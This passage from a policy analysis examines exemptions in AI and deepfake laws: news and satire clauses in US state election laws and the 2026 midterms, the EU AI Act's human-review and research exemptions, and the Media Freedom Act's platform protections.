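Utah's law, as the Wyoming Legislature described it in 2024, requires labels only from candidates' committees, political action committees, political issues committees, parties and anyone else spending a campaign contribution. A newspaper or website owner outside that list can post an unlabelled fake, so the law exempts them without needing a news clause.

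Alabama's clause, as described earlier, asks a news website only to acknowledge questions about the clip's authenticity.

Connecticut's 2026 bill, HB 5342, went much further. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would have exempted four groups:

- Broadcasters and streaming services could show a deepfake in a "bona fide newscast", interview, documentary or on-the-spot coverage of news.
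- Websites and periodicals could publish one as part of their "routine carriage of news and commentary of general interest".
- Internet, satellite and cable companies would not be liable for content that they merely transmit for others.
- Parody and satire were exempt, provided that a reasonable person would not believe the events had happened.

The bill required both kinds of news outlet to keep the clip's disclaimer or add one, and to state clearly in their coverage that the clip was a deepfake. In live coverage, broadcasters did not have to add a disclaimer, or mention a deepfake that they had no reason to suspect.

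With these conditions, the news exemption freed publishers from almost no requirements. The bill already let anyone distribute a deepfake that carried the disclaimer and, if it altered existing footage, cited the original. A newspaper using the exemption could leave out the citation, but it had to add a statement of its own. The exemption offered so little that a political group would have had no reason to set up a sham newspaper to use it.

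A legislative committee endorsed the Connecticut bill in April 2026, but it failed in May, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*. Bills on the same subject also failed in the state in 2024 and 2025.

Minnesota's law comes closest to exempting nobody. According to WashU Law, it prohibits unauthorised deepfakes of candidates, labelled or not, if the person spreading them intends to injure the candidate or influence the election. A newsroom exposing a fake would probably escape liability because it lacks that intent, so its protection depends on how a prosecutor or judge interprets its motives. The FEC avoids that question when it applies the press exemption.

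### Five cases

An outright exemption lets an outlet present a fake as fact, while a conditional one lets the outlet show the fake only if it doesn't pass it off as real. The table shows how each design treats an unlabelled clip in which a candidate appears to admit taking a bribe. The clip is shown within the 90 days and without the candidate's consent.

| Who shows the clip | Outright exemption for news outlets | Exemption only with a label, as in Connecticut's bill |
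|---|---|---|
| A television network, in a report that the clip is fake | Exempt | Exempt once it adds the disclaimer |
| A partisan "local news" site, as fact | Exempt if the site routinely carries news | Covered |
| A candidate, on their own podcast | Doubtful; depends on whether the podcast counts as a news outlet | Covered |
| An influencer, on a personal account | Covered, unless the account passes as a news outlet | Covered |
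| A rival campaign, in a paid television advertisement | Campaign covered; the station needs its own exemption | Campaign covered; station protected in two situations |

The network has little to lose under either design. The two designs differ most for the partisan site. Courier Newsroom, with its reporters and daily articles, would have had little trouble showing that it routinely carried news. Under an outright exemption, it could have posted the bribery clip without comment. Alabama's wording would have required slightly more, but a site could comply by adding a line like "some have questioned whether this video is real", which might even make the clip more interesting to readers.

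Unlike the federal press exemption, Connecticut's news clause did not exclude outlets that a candidate owns or controls, such as the candidate's podcast. The label requirement made that exclusion hardly necessary, but a state that copied the clause without the label would give every candidate with a regular talk show a way to avoid the law's restrictions. The bill's audio rule was also clumsy. It required a spoken disclaimer at the beginning and end of an audio communication and, if the communication was longer than a minute, at least every thirty seconds. If "communication" means the whole episode and not just the clip, an hour-long podcast would have to repeat the warning about 120 times.

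Whether the influencer must label the clip depends on whom the labelling duty covers. Utah's law would cover an influencer who spent a campaign's money on the post, but not one who posted the same clip for free. Oregon's duty is not limited to campaigns in this way. An outright news exemption may wrongly leave out a freelance reporter who debunks the clip on a personal account, but under Connecticut's bill she could simply have labelled it. Anyone could have done the same, so no official would have had to decide whether she was a journalist. The long dispute over whether the law can define the press matters much less if the press gets only a small privilege.

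A campaign that buys a television advertisement cannot claim to be reporting news. The station may have to air it, because federal law forbids broadcasters to censor material from legally qualified candidates. Connecticut's bill therefore exempted any station that federal law required to run the advertisement. For other political advertisements, the station could make the buyer attest that the advertisement contained no deceptive synthetic media. The station was then not liable unless it learned that the attestation was false and kept broadcasting. A buyer who lied faced up to 364 days in prison and a $2,000 fine. This seems a sensible way to protect the station, since the buyer is the one who knows how the video was made.

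### Satire and the courts

Courts have struck down election deepfake laws mainly in cases brought by people who make or host satire. In September 2024 California enacted AB 2839, which banned certain materially deceptive election content from 120 days before an election, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued on the day the governor signed them. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and the platforms X and Rumble later joined the litigation.

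Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks. He wrote that the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel", and in August 2025 he blocked it permanently under the First Amendment, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. The state appealed the next month.

California's AB 2839 allowed satire, but only with a label saying that someone had manipulated the content for satire or parody, in text at least as large as the largest text in the video. Mendez found that the label would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. This kind of conditional exemption works well for news, but it failed for satire. The Wiley alert attributes the rulings in both California and Hawaii to the lack of an exemption for satire, which is too simple an explanation for California.

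A warning label barely affects a journalist's report exposing a fake, but it can ruin a parody, which often needs the audience to work out the joke. Lawmakers can therefore ask newsrooms for a label, but courts are likely to want an unconditional exemption for satire.

Connecticut's satire clause had no labelling condition, but it added little to the bill, which already covered only media that a reasonable person would believe. The clause exempted only satire that fell outside that definition, so a parody that a reasonable person would believe was covered, whatever its author intended. Such a clause is hard to misuse, because a campaign cannot escape by calling a convincing fake a joke. But it gives less protection than the word "satire" suggests to satirists whose work is subtle or whose clips other people repost without context.

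MultiState (2025) quotes reasoning that points to a narrower law, limited to false speech that "actually causes voter interference, coercion, or intimidation". Such a law would need fewer exemptions because it would cover less speech. But it probably would not cover a fake confession to bribery, which might change votes without stopping anyone from voting.

In the AB 2655 case, Mendez instead held that Section 230 overrode California's law as applied to X and Rumble. That federal statute protects online services from most liability for what their users post. He did not rule on the companies' free speech arguments. Because federal law already protects platforms from much of what a state could demand, leaving them out of a state's list of exemptions may make little practical difference.

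The Hawaii court also relied on the First Amendment. Both states have since turned to laws that are not specific to elections. In July 2026, Hawaii passed a ban on deepfakes in advertisements without the subject's consent, and California's AI Transparency Act began requiring disclosures on AI-generated images in August. The rulings did not affect a third California law, AB 2355, which requires political committees to label their AI-made advertisements.

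Minnesota's ban was still in effect in August 2026, according to Axios. Kohls also challenged this law, but a federal judge refused to block it in January 2025. She found that he had no standing to sue because the law covers only fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, and his videos were parody. A Republican state legislator who sued with him had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. The judge did not decide whether the ban is constitutional. X filed its own suit that April. The January ruling suggests that a careful definition can exclude satirists from a law, and keep them out of court, without a separate exemption, although California's defeat shows how strongly judges may react to a broad definition.

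### What happened in the 2026 midterms

Political advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The best evidence on labelling comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. By 11 October it had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose this (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

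The true share without a label is probably higher. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers found the videos through news reports, by searching for AI disclaimers and by watching for AI visuals, and these methods find labelled advertisements most easily. An advertisement without a label does not necessarily break the law. Some of the videos used AI only in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, which laws on deceptive depictions of real people would usually not cover.

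News exemptions explain very little of the gap, because the videos were paid advertising and a campaign buying airtime cannot claim to be a newscast. Republican campaigns and political action committees accounted for 81% of the videos. The count would miss a deepfake that a friendly news site published as an article and did not pay to promote, so the midterm figures provide little evidence about whether anyone abused the news exemptions.

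Gaps in coverage explain more than the news exemptions do. Laws were in effect in 29 states, and the other 21 had none. Higginbotham (2026) reported in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* that AI-made advertisements had run in races in both states, neither of which required a label. Massachusetts passed a law in November 2024 that expired the following February, so it covered neither the 2024 election nor the 2026 midterms. The state's House approved two new bills in February 2026, but the Senate had not acted on them by late August, according to Curi and Deehan (2026) in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*.

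Federal regulators did not fill these gaps. In 2023 the FEC asked for public comment on whether to amend its rules to address deliberately deceptive AI in campaign advertisements, as the Illinois News Bureau noted. In September 2024 it decided against a new rule, saying its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied whatever technology a campaign used. That ban mostly covers people who falsely claim to speak or raise money for a candidate, so it does not cover most fake confessions. The FCC proposed in July 2024 that broadcasters announce when a political advertisement contained AI-generated content, but had not adopted the rule by the midterms. In July 2026 a senator introduced the *AI Ads Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would extend the misrepresentation ban to AI content.

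The lack of a law in 21 states cannot be the whole explanation. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that ads made with AI ran in 34 states, so at least 13 of those states had a law.

Some of the videos in those states appeared too early for the bans to apply. In Texas, Senator John Cornyn posted a fake video on 21 January that showed a rival, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog". It had no disclosure, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), but it appeared 41 days before the primary, and Texas's ban covers only the 30 days before an election. In the spring, almost six months before the general election, an outside group called Citizens for Sanity posted lifelike fakes of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. In one, PolitiFact reported, he appeared to say that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". His opponent,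 Ken Paxton, later ran an advertisement in which an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a fabricated monologue on God and gender.

The satire exemption probably accounts for some of the unlabelled videos, though nobody has measured how many. Michigan Public (2026) described a campaign season of obviously absurd fakes, including one in which a Republican candidate for governor chased Democrats with a tractor. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican legislator who co-sponsored Michigan's AI law, credited it with preventing more realistic fakes. He has an interest in saying so, and campaigns may have found that jokes spread better. If he is right, the exemption is doing what lawmakers wanted, since it leaves ridicule alone and pushes campaigns away from deception. But ridicule can still mislead, and a viewer of Paxton's absurd-looking advertisement could come away believing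 that Talarico had said something similar.

The remaining explanation is weak enforcement. If coverage were the main problem, labelling should have become more common once the 90-day windows opened on 5 August. Wesleyan's counts show the opposite:

| Count | Videos found | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | 31% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | 27% |

The May figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. Going by the last two rows, only eight or nine of the 56 videos added after early September had a label, about one in seven. Some of those videos may have run earlier, and spending may have shifted towards states without a law, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

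Despite New York's election deepfake law, Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, released a 43-second video in which AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, strolled through a park and talked in a way that made them look bad. Small text showed who had paid for the video, but nothing disclosed the use of AI (Goldin, 2026, *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*). The state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August. Blakeman might argue that the video is satire, and the board would then have to decide whether a reasonable viewer would believe it.

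The test case for Oregon's two-year-old law was Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who posted many AI videos while running for Congress. He lost the primary in May, and OPB (2026) reported in July that the Secretary of State's office was investigating whether he should have disclosed the use of AI.

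## Human editorial review as the test for AI-written news

The EU AI Act's labelling rules exempt AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes responsibility for it. News organisations get no exemption of their own, so a newspaper, a weather service and a lone blogger qualify on the same terms. Officials don't have to decide who counts as the press, which American regulators have argued over since 1974.

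The rules, in Article 50(4), apply to "deployers", meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. They took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect six days earlier, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not change this date, according to the law firm Cobalt. It also gave companies whose AI generators were already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

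### Deepfakes and satire

A deployer who makes a deepfake must disclose that AI made or altered it, even if an editor has reviewed it. For example, a newspaper that generates a video of a minister to illustrate an article has to label the video.

However, the duty falls only on whoever used the AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret the article but are not binding, exclude broadcasters and platforms that merely pass on what others have made. A newsroom that shows someone else's fake to expose it therefore seems to need no exemption, whereas it would need one in American states whose laws cover everyone who distributes a fake. Under the same reading, a partisan site that posts someone else's fake as fact has no duty to label it, provided the site had no say in making it. The maker must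 still label the fake, but that duty can be enforced only if the maker can be found.

A lighter duty applies to deepfakes in "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" works. The deployer must still disclose the fake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. The guidelines interpret "evidently" strictly. The ordinary duty applies if the audience might not recognise a clip as satire, and a clip that both informs and entertains counts as informative. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, lets an online satirist put the label beside the video instead of on it. That avoids the problem that helped defeat California's law, whose label would have filled the screen. A campaign would gain little by passing off a convincing fake as satire, since even real satire needs some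 disclosure.

### What counts as review

Deployers must also disclose that AI wrote or altered text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". This duty falls away if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (A separate exemption covers uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.)

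The guidelines define the public interest broadly, including politics, health, consumer safety and the economy. An AI summary of a reporter's article about a town council, published on a newspaper's website, also counts. A chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see does not count, because nobody has published it.

The Commission treats review and editorial control as two ways to meet the same condition:

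- Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text. Checking its facts is the minimum.
- Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance, and uses that power in practice.

Human editorial review does not include spell-checking, review by another AI system, a written editorial policy that nobody applies, or "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement". If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the text loses the exemption.

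Taylor Wessing, a law firm, had read "human review" as the weaker of the two terms, a compliance check that ends in a yes or no. The Commission's reading leaves much less room for that interpretation. The European Commission's *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (2026), published in May, already excluded cursory approval. The final version in July added the rules on automated review and later AI edits, and the explicit minimum of fact-checking.

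Publishers must keep less evidence of review than first proposed, even though the standard of review rose. Under the first draft of the code, which the European Commission (2025) released that December, a publisher relying on the exemption would have recorded the date of each review and a reference to the approved version. The second draft, from the European Commission (2026) in March, dropped both items but still called for "minimal documentation". Under the final code, signatories are asked for the name, role and contact details of whoever is responsible and an overview of their procedures and staff, but they need not document individual reviews. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

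Journalists have reasons to dislike logs that a government might demand, and the code includes a promise to protect editorial independence and sources. But a date and a version number reveal no source, and most publishing software stores both anyway. Without these records, an authority checking whether anyone reviewed a particular article has little evidence except the publisher's word.

By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed the code's section for deployers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include the Lithuanian news sites Delfi and 15min, several Greek news sites, and many consultancies and advertising agencies. Supervisors will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Publishers that have not signed must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information.

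### A promise of review as protection on platforms

Under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, the same promise of review also helps protect news outlets from sudden removal by very large online platforms. To qualify, an outlet must declare to the platform that it is a media service provider, is editorially independent of governments and political parties, and does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. It must also answer to a media regulator or a recognised system of editorial standards.

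If a platform then wants to remove or restrict the outlet's content for breaking its terms of use, it must first give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply. It can still go ahead after that. The period can be shorter in a crisis, and the protection does not cover illegal content or measures to protect children.

The platform decides whether to accept a declaration. If it reasonably doubts that the outlet is subject to a regulator or a recognised self-regulatory body, it must ask that regulator or body. It does not have to ask about the outlet's promise about AI. If the platform rejects the declaration, the outlet can turn to mediation or an out-of-court dispute body. The European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026) explain how platforms should set up the declaration system.

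Publishers want this protection because a platform can cut off their readers without warning. The EBU (2025), which represents public broadcasters, complained of "arbitrary and opaque" moderation and said the platforms had shown little interest in following the EU's digital rules. Timing also matters more for news than for most posts. A story restored a week later has usually lost most of its readers, so a warning before removal is worth more to a newsroom than a right to appeal afterwards.

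EU DisinfoLab (2026), an anti-disinformation group, objected in June to proposals to copy Article 18 into the EU's directive on broadcasters and video services. It argued that illegitimate outlets can declare themselves media and that platforms have no incentive to check. The Commission, it added, had refused even to have each declaration copied automatically to the national media regulator. The group also thought the problem unproven, since nobody had produced data on how often platforms wrongly remove news. It also noted that users can already appeal under the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms. Those appeals led to the reversal of fifty million decisions in two years.

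The reversals can support either side, because they also show that platforms make many mistakes. EU DisinfoLab's talk of "impunity" also goes too far, since the platform can act after a day. Its point about incentives is harder to refute. A platform loses little by accepting a false declaration but faces a public row if it rejects a real newspaper, so platforms will probably accept most declarations that look plausible. A 24-hour delay also helps a site that produces articles by the hundred more than it helps a newspaper. If the platform warns the site about a false story on Monday, the site has a full day to collect clicks on it and publish several hundred more.

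### One editor and 400 articles

Suppose a website uses AI to write 400 articles a day on politics and health, and one editor approves all of them in an eight-hour shift. The editor has 72 seconds for each article. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 290 words, with none left to look anything up.

Yew and colleagues call a person added in this way a "human veneer". They were describing firms that try to escape the Act's definition of an AI system, and warned that the person may do nothing to reduce the risk, because people tend to rely too much on what AI tells them. The idea fits Article 50(4) even better, because human review is half of what that exemption requires, whereas under the definition, human involvement only helps a firm argue that its system isn't covered.

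The Commission's guidelines plainly exclude an editor who takes 72 seconds. But the Act itself refers only to "a process of human review", and only the Court of Justice can settle what that means. Until it does, it is unclear whether such a quick review is lawful avoidance or unlawful evasion. Publishers have noticed the gap. "EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions", an August 2026 *Search Engine Journal* article for people who run commercial websites, described the exemptions as a way to let some publishers "off the hook" and asked whether a passing glance would be enough.

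The savings from a veneer are large. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that an editor costs €250 a day.

| Time spent on each article | Editors needed for 400 articles | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 72 seconds | 1 | €250 |
| 5 minutes | about 4 | about €1,040 |
| 15 minutes | 12 or 13 | about €3,125 |

In the formula for when relabelling is worthwhile, *K* is usually the cost of compliance. Adding a label costs almost nothing, so *K* here is the income the site would lose if readers or advertisers avoided labelled articles. If that loss exceeds the €250 a day that superficial review costs, the site gains by paying for the review, as long as the risk of a fine is small. Fines for small companies are capped at 3% of turnover, so a site with a turnover of €200,000 risks at most €6,000, which is less than the cost of two days of proper review.

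An authority could catch the most obvious cases by dividing the number of articles by the number of editors, since article counts are public and signatories to the code must describe their staff. But a network could hide the ratio by spreading its articles over fifty sites and naming the same person as editor of each.

A publisher might also try to shift the labelling duty to a supplier. Under the guidelines, a company that orders an advertisement is not a deployer if it does not decide whether or how the agency uses AI. A site that buys finished articles might claim that it is not a deployer either, leaving the labelling to a contractor unknown to its readers.

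### How many automated news sites there are

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, found 49 automated news sites in May 2023, 1,271 by May 2025 and more than 2,000 by that October. Its analysts list a site only if there is clear evidence that AI produced a substantial part of the content, there is strong evidence that the site publishes it without significant human oversight, an ordinary reader could mistake the articles for human work, and the site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

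Those conditions nearly describe the publishers Article 50(4) is aimed at, though the count covers sites worldwide, not only those with readers in the EU. The count is probably far too low, because one of the signs NewsGuard's analysts look for is a chatbot's error message left in an article. An editor can delete that in 72 seconds, which makes the site harder to tell from a real one. Some of the count's growth may come from better searching.

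Automated text is common in ordinary newspapers too. Russell and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector over 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American papers had published online in summer 2025. They estimated that AI had written roughly 9%, wholly or in part. Of 100 flagged articles the researchers read, five disclosed the use of AI. The papers had no duty to disclose it, and editors may have checked every word. A detector can find signs that AI wrote a text but not whether a person reviewed it, so an outsider who sees an unlabelled AI article in Europe cannot know whether the publisher qualifies for the exemption or is ignoring the law. Bouché, Helberger and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as media technology*, observe that several newsrooms are moving from experiments to large-scale use, and that a few have AI produce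 simple stories almost on its own.

### How well people catch errors in AI text

Even an honest reviewer with enough time may miss mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from a chatbot. All the doctors had taken a course that included how to judge AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors had the expertise that the Commission asks of a reviewer, but they scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors who saw only correct suggestions.

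The form of a text also affects how well people judge it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A polished news article explains a lot and rarely contradicts itself, which makes it hard to review.

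Neither experiment tested news editors at work. An editor whose name is on the page may take more care than a volunteer in a study, and newsrooms can require links to sources. But the participants had less to check than an editor with 400 articles, and they were not paid to meet a quota.

### Whether responsibility or review does the work

The review test improves on the American press exemptions in several ways. It disregards a publisher's viewpoint, as the FEC tries to, and also its size and track record, which kept Citizens United from getting the exemption in 2004. CNTI's *Journalism’s New Frontier*, an analysis of 188 AI strategies, laws and policies from around the world, warns that governments can turn official definitions of journalism against the press, but Article 50(4) doesn't need such a definition. The test also does little harm when it wrongly excludes someone. A blogger who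 wants to stay anonymous may be unable to publish the contact details that the guidelines call for, but she can still publish the article with a label.

To meet the condition that someone must hold editorial responsibility, a company only needs a line on its website. The guidelines let that line name a company instead of a person, and the final version also accepts a job title. But outsiders can check this condition more easily than human review. A regulator or an injured reader can quickly see whether a site names anyone, and then knows where to send a complaint or a legal claim. They can't see whether a review took place, and the final code doesn't require a record of one.

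So most of the test's effect comes from editorial responsibility, mainly because it makes review worth paying for. A newspaper that can lose a libel case has reason to check an AI article about a local businessman properly, whatever the AI Act requires. It has less reason to check one about diets, because a false claim that defames nobody seldom leads to a lawsuit. For articles like that, the duty to review is the only pressure on the publisher, and an authority can hardly verify that half of the test.

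Editorial responsibility also works as a safeguard only if the publisher has something to lose. A partisan newsroom like Courier does, because it has reporters and a reputation. The owner of fifty automated sites may name a shell company with no assets as the responsible publisher and, if it is fined, register another.

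## Research exemptions in the EU AI Act and models used only inside a lab

The research exemptions in the EU AI Act depend on what a developer intends. That is even harder to check than whether an editor reviewed an AI-written article, since such a review leaves few traces. The research exemptions also remove more obligations, because a developer whose system counts as research escapes the entire Act, while a publisher that passes the review test only avoids a label.

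### Two exemptions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone built them and put them into service. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, but the Act still applies to testing in real-world conditions.

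Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, call Article 2(6) the scientific-use exemption and Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption. The first covers finished systems used as research tools, and the second covers unfinished systems, which may well become commercial products.

Recital 25, which the AI Act Explorer reproduces, limits both research exemptions. Product research is exempt only until the result goes on the market or into service, after which the Act applies as usual. A system that fails the test in Article 2(6) stays regulated even if people use it for research, so a chatbot that a laboratory subscribes to is not exempt just because scientists use it. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles but are not bound by them.

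Article 2(8) may add very little. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that the Act's main duties begin when a developer places a system on the market or puts it into service, so a clause that excludes everything earlier is mostly redundant. On that view, the most important part of the clause is the one that excludes real-world testing from the exemption.

Whether the research exemption applies can depend on the developer's intent. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a device in a hospital room that streams conversations between patients and doctors to a developer's lab, where a model makes predictions that no doctor sees. If the model is meant for diagnosis, the developer is probably testing it for its intended purpose outside the lab, and needs the patients' consent and official approval. If the developer is using the same setup only to check the hardware and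 the data connection, the work may still count as development.

A developer could also split a diagnostic product into three parts, declare only the harmless image-processing part for real-world testing, and keep the two diagnostic models officially in the lab while training them on the data. Meszaros and colleagues invented these scenarios to help regulators, and think that anyone who tried them would probably break the law.

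Article 2(6) has a different gap, because neither the Act nor EU law in general has a single definition of scientific research. The preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, interprets the term broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. REACH, the EU's chemicals law, limits it to work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats product development separately. A company that builds an AI system to find cheaper ways of training its models would be doing scientific research by the GDPR's standard but product development by REACH's. Recital 25 of the AI Act also separates scientific from product-oriented research, which favours the narrower reading.

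### Four combinations

To qualify for the exemption in Article 2(6), a developer must build the system only for research and put it into service only for research. The table follows the analysis by Meszaros and colleagues.

| Built only for research? | Put into service only for research? | Example | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A university builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only in its laboratory. | Yes |
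| Yes | No | A hospital starts using the university's system to diagnose patients. | No |
| No | Yes | A team starts building a tool to detect melanoma in patients, changes its mind, and finishes and uses it only for research. | Unclear |
| No | No | A hospital's research unit builds a tool to diagnose lung cancer and uses it in routine care. | No |

The melanoma team does not meet the wording of the exemption, because it did not set out to build a research tool. Meszaros and colleagues think that refusing the exemption would be illogical, since no patient will ever depend on the tool. But if only the final use mattered, a company could build a complete medical product and call it research at the last moment. A regulator could perhaps look at what the team did after it changed its mind. A team that collected new data and redesigned the tool around a scientific question has a better claim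 to the exemption than one that only rewrote the description.

Meszaros and colleagues have no doubt that a company's lung cancer tool stays regulated even when a university buys it purely to study it, because the company built it for diagnosis. The University of Girona similarly advises its staff in *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation* that tools already on the market do not qualify for the research exemption.

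This can catch people the Act ought to help. Wernick and Meding note that the Act prohibits some uses of AI, including certain kinds of emotion recognition. A researcher who runs such a product to show how badly it works may be liable for using it, because it was not built for research. A newsroom that has to show a fake to expose it has the same problem, and many American states have written an exemption for that.

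In the second row's case, once a hospital uses the university's system on patients, someone has to meet the Act's requirements, which include records of how the developers chose and prepared the training data. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether a trained model must then be checked all the way back to its origin, and call that practically impossible. A research group that hopes for clinical use therefore has a good reason to keep these records from the start, even while it is exempt.

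### When publishing ends the exemption

Some researchers complain that the exemptions are too narrow. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wernick and Meding (2026) argue that ordinary academic publishing can make a university subject to the whole Act. They made the same argument in 2025 in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*.

Suppose a university group studying bias in hiring trains a system that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk areas. While the group is building the system, Article 2(8) exempts its work. When the group runs the system in its own experiments, it puts the system into service for its own use, and Article 2(6) exempts it. The group then submits a paper and uploads the system to a public repository so that others can check the results, as leading conferences encourage.

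Uploading a system may end the exemption. A developer places a system on the market only by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a free download can count. If the upload qualifies, Article 2(8) stops applying at that moment. According to Wernick and Meding, Article 2(6) would not exempt the system either, because it covers systems "put into service" and does not mention placing on the market. Meszaros and colleagues would also exempt a system placed on the market solely for research, but the article does not say this.

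The group would then have the same duties as a company selling recruitment software. It would have to run a risk management system for as long as the software exists, document its design choices, and plan for failures and cyberattacks. An open-source licence would not exempt it, since the Act's open-source exemption excludes high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. For recruitment and similar systems, the new date agreed in May 2026 was 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

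Whether any of this happens depends on how "commercial" is interpreted. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product law, the term covers goods supplied in a business-related context, which can include a non-profit's activities but not occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists. Wernick and Meding expect a broad reading that includes universities. They argue that many high-risk systems belong to public authorities, which a narrow reading would leave outside the Act.

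That argument is weaker than it looks, because the definition of "putting into service" does not mention commerce. A ministry that builds a system to decide on benefits and then uses it is regulated whatever "commercial" means. A narrow reading of that word would free the university's upload from the rules, but not the ministry's system. An employer who downloaded the university's system and used it on real applicants would also have duties.

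Wernick and Meding concede that regulators are unlikely to make research organisations a priority. They worry more about university lawyers, who may advise against publishing when they can't rule out a breach. Because the GDPR caused trouble for medical research for years after it passed, they put the chance that the AI Act influences research at more than 50%. Bizzaro and Napolitano also compare the Act to the GDPR, whose research provisions they describe as more formal than effective. Both forecasts rest on the GDPR's history, so they are reasonable guesses about what lawyers will do, but not yet evidence that the AI Act has kept anyone from publishing.

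Wernick and Meding suggest ways for researchers to protect themselves. Because the high-risk duties apply to AI systems, a group could publish only the model (the trained numerical weights), without the demonstration website that would turn it into a system. It could also state that the intended purpose is scientific research, or restrict other uses in the licence. They admit that nobody knows how well such disclaimers would hold up. If a disclaimer were enough to protect a university, it would also protect a recruitment company that sold its product "for research only" without checking its customers closely. Wernick and Meding want any relief for academics to exclude such cases.

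Clearer guidance would help. In late 2025 the Commission acknowledged that both exemptions need guidelines, mainly because of medical research. Interoperable Europe, an EU website on digital public services, lists the research exemptions among the subjects stakeholders had asked for more detail on.

### Colonna's warning about arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply to it. Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, argued in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, that its research exemption would allow this. According to Aalborg University's announcement of her talk, *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), her starting point was that modern research crosses disciplines and combines public and private bodies, and that the proposal did not take this into account. If a university, a hospital and a software company build a system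 together, the university may want a publication and the company a product, and the partners can describe the project by whichever aim is more convenient. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, likewise warn that the research exemption may be misused.

The final Act leaves less room for this than the question in Colonna's title might suggest. A project in which one partner wants a product has trouble showing that research is its "sole purpose". Both exemptions also end when the system reaches customers or patients. A company that relabels product development as research therefore gains time and saves some early compliance costs, but it can't sell the product without complying. It would have to do much of the early work anyway, as Colonna has noted, because providers need to plan for compliance during development.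 Passing research results to a company may be a better way around the rules.

The exemptions most benefit companies that profit from using an AI system themselves and so do not need to sell it. The companies that build the most capable AI models are in that position.

### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment means using an AI model only inside the company that developed it. Pistillo gives several examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Google DeepMind used its coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, to make Google's data centres more efficient and to speed up Gemini's training. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in early 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

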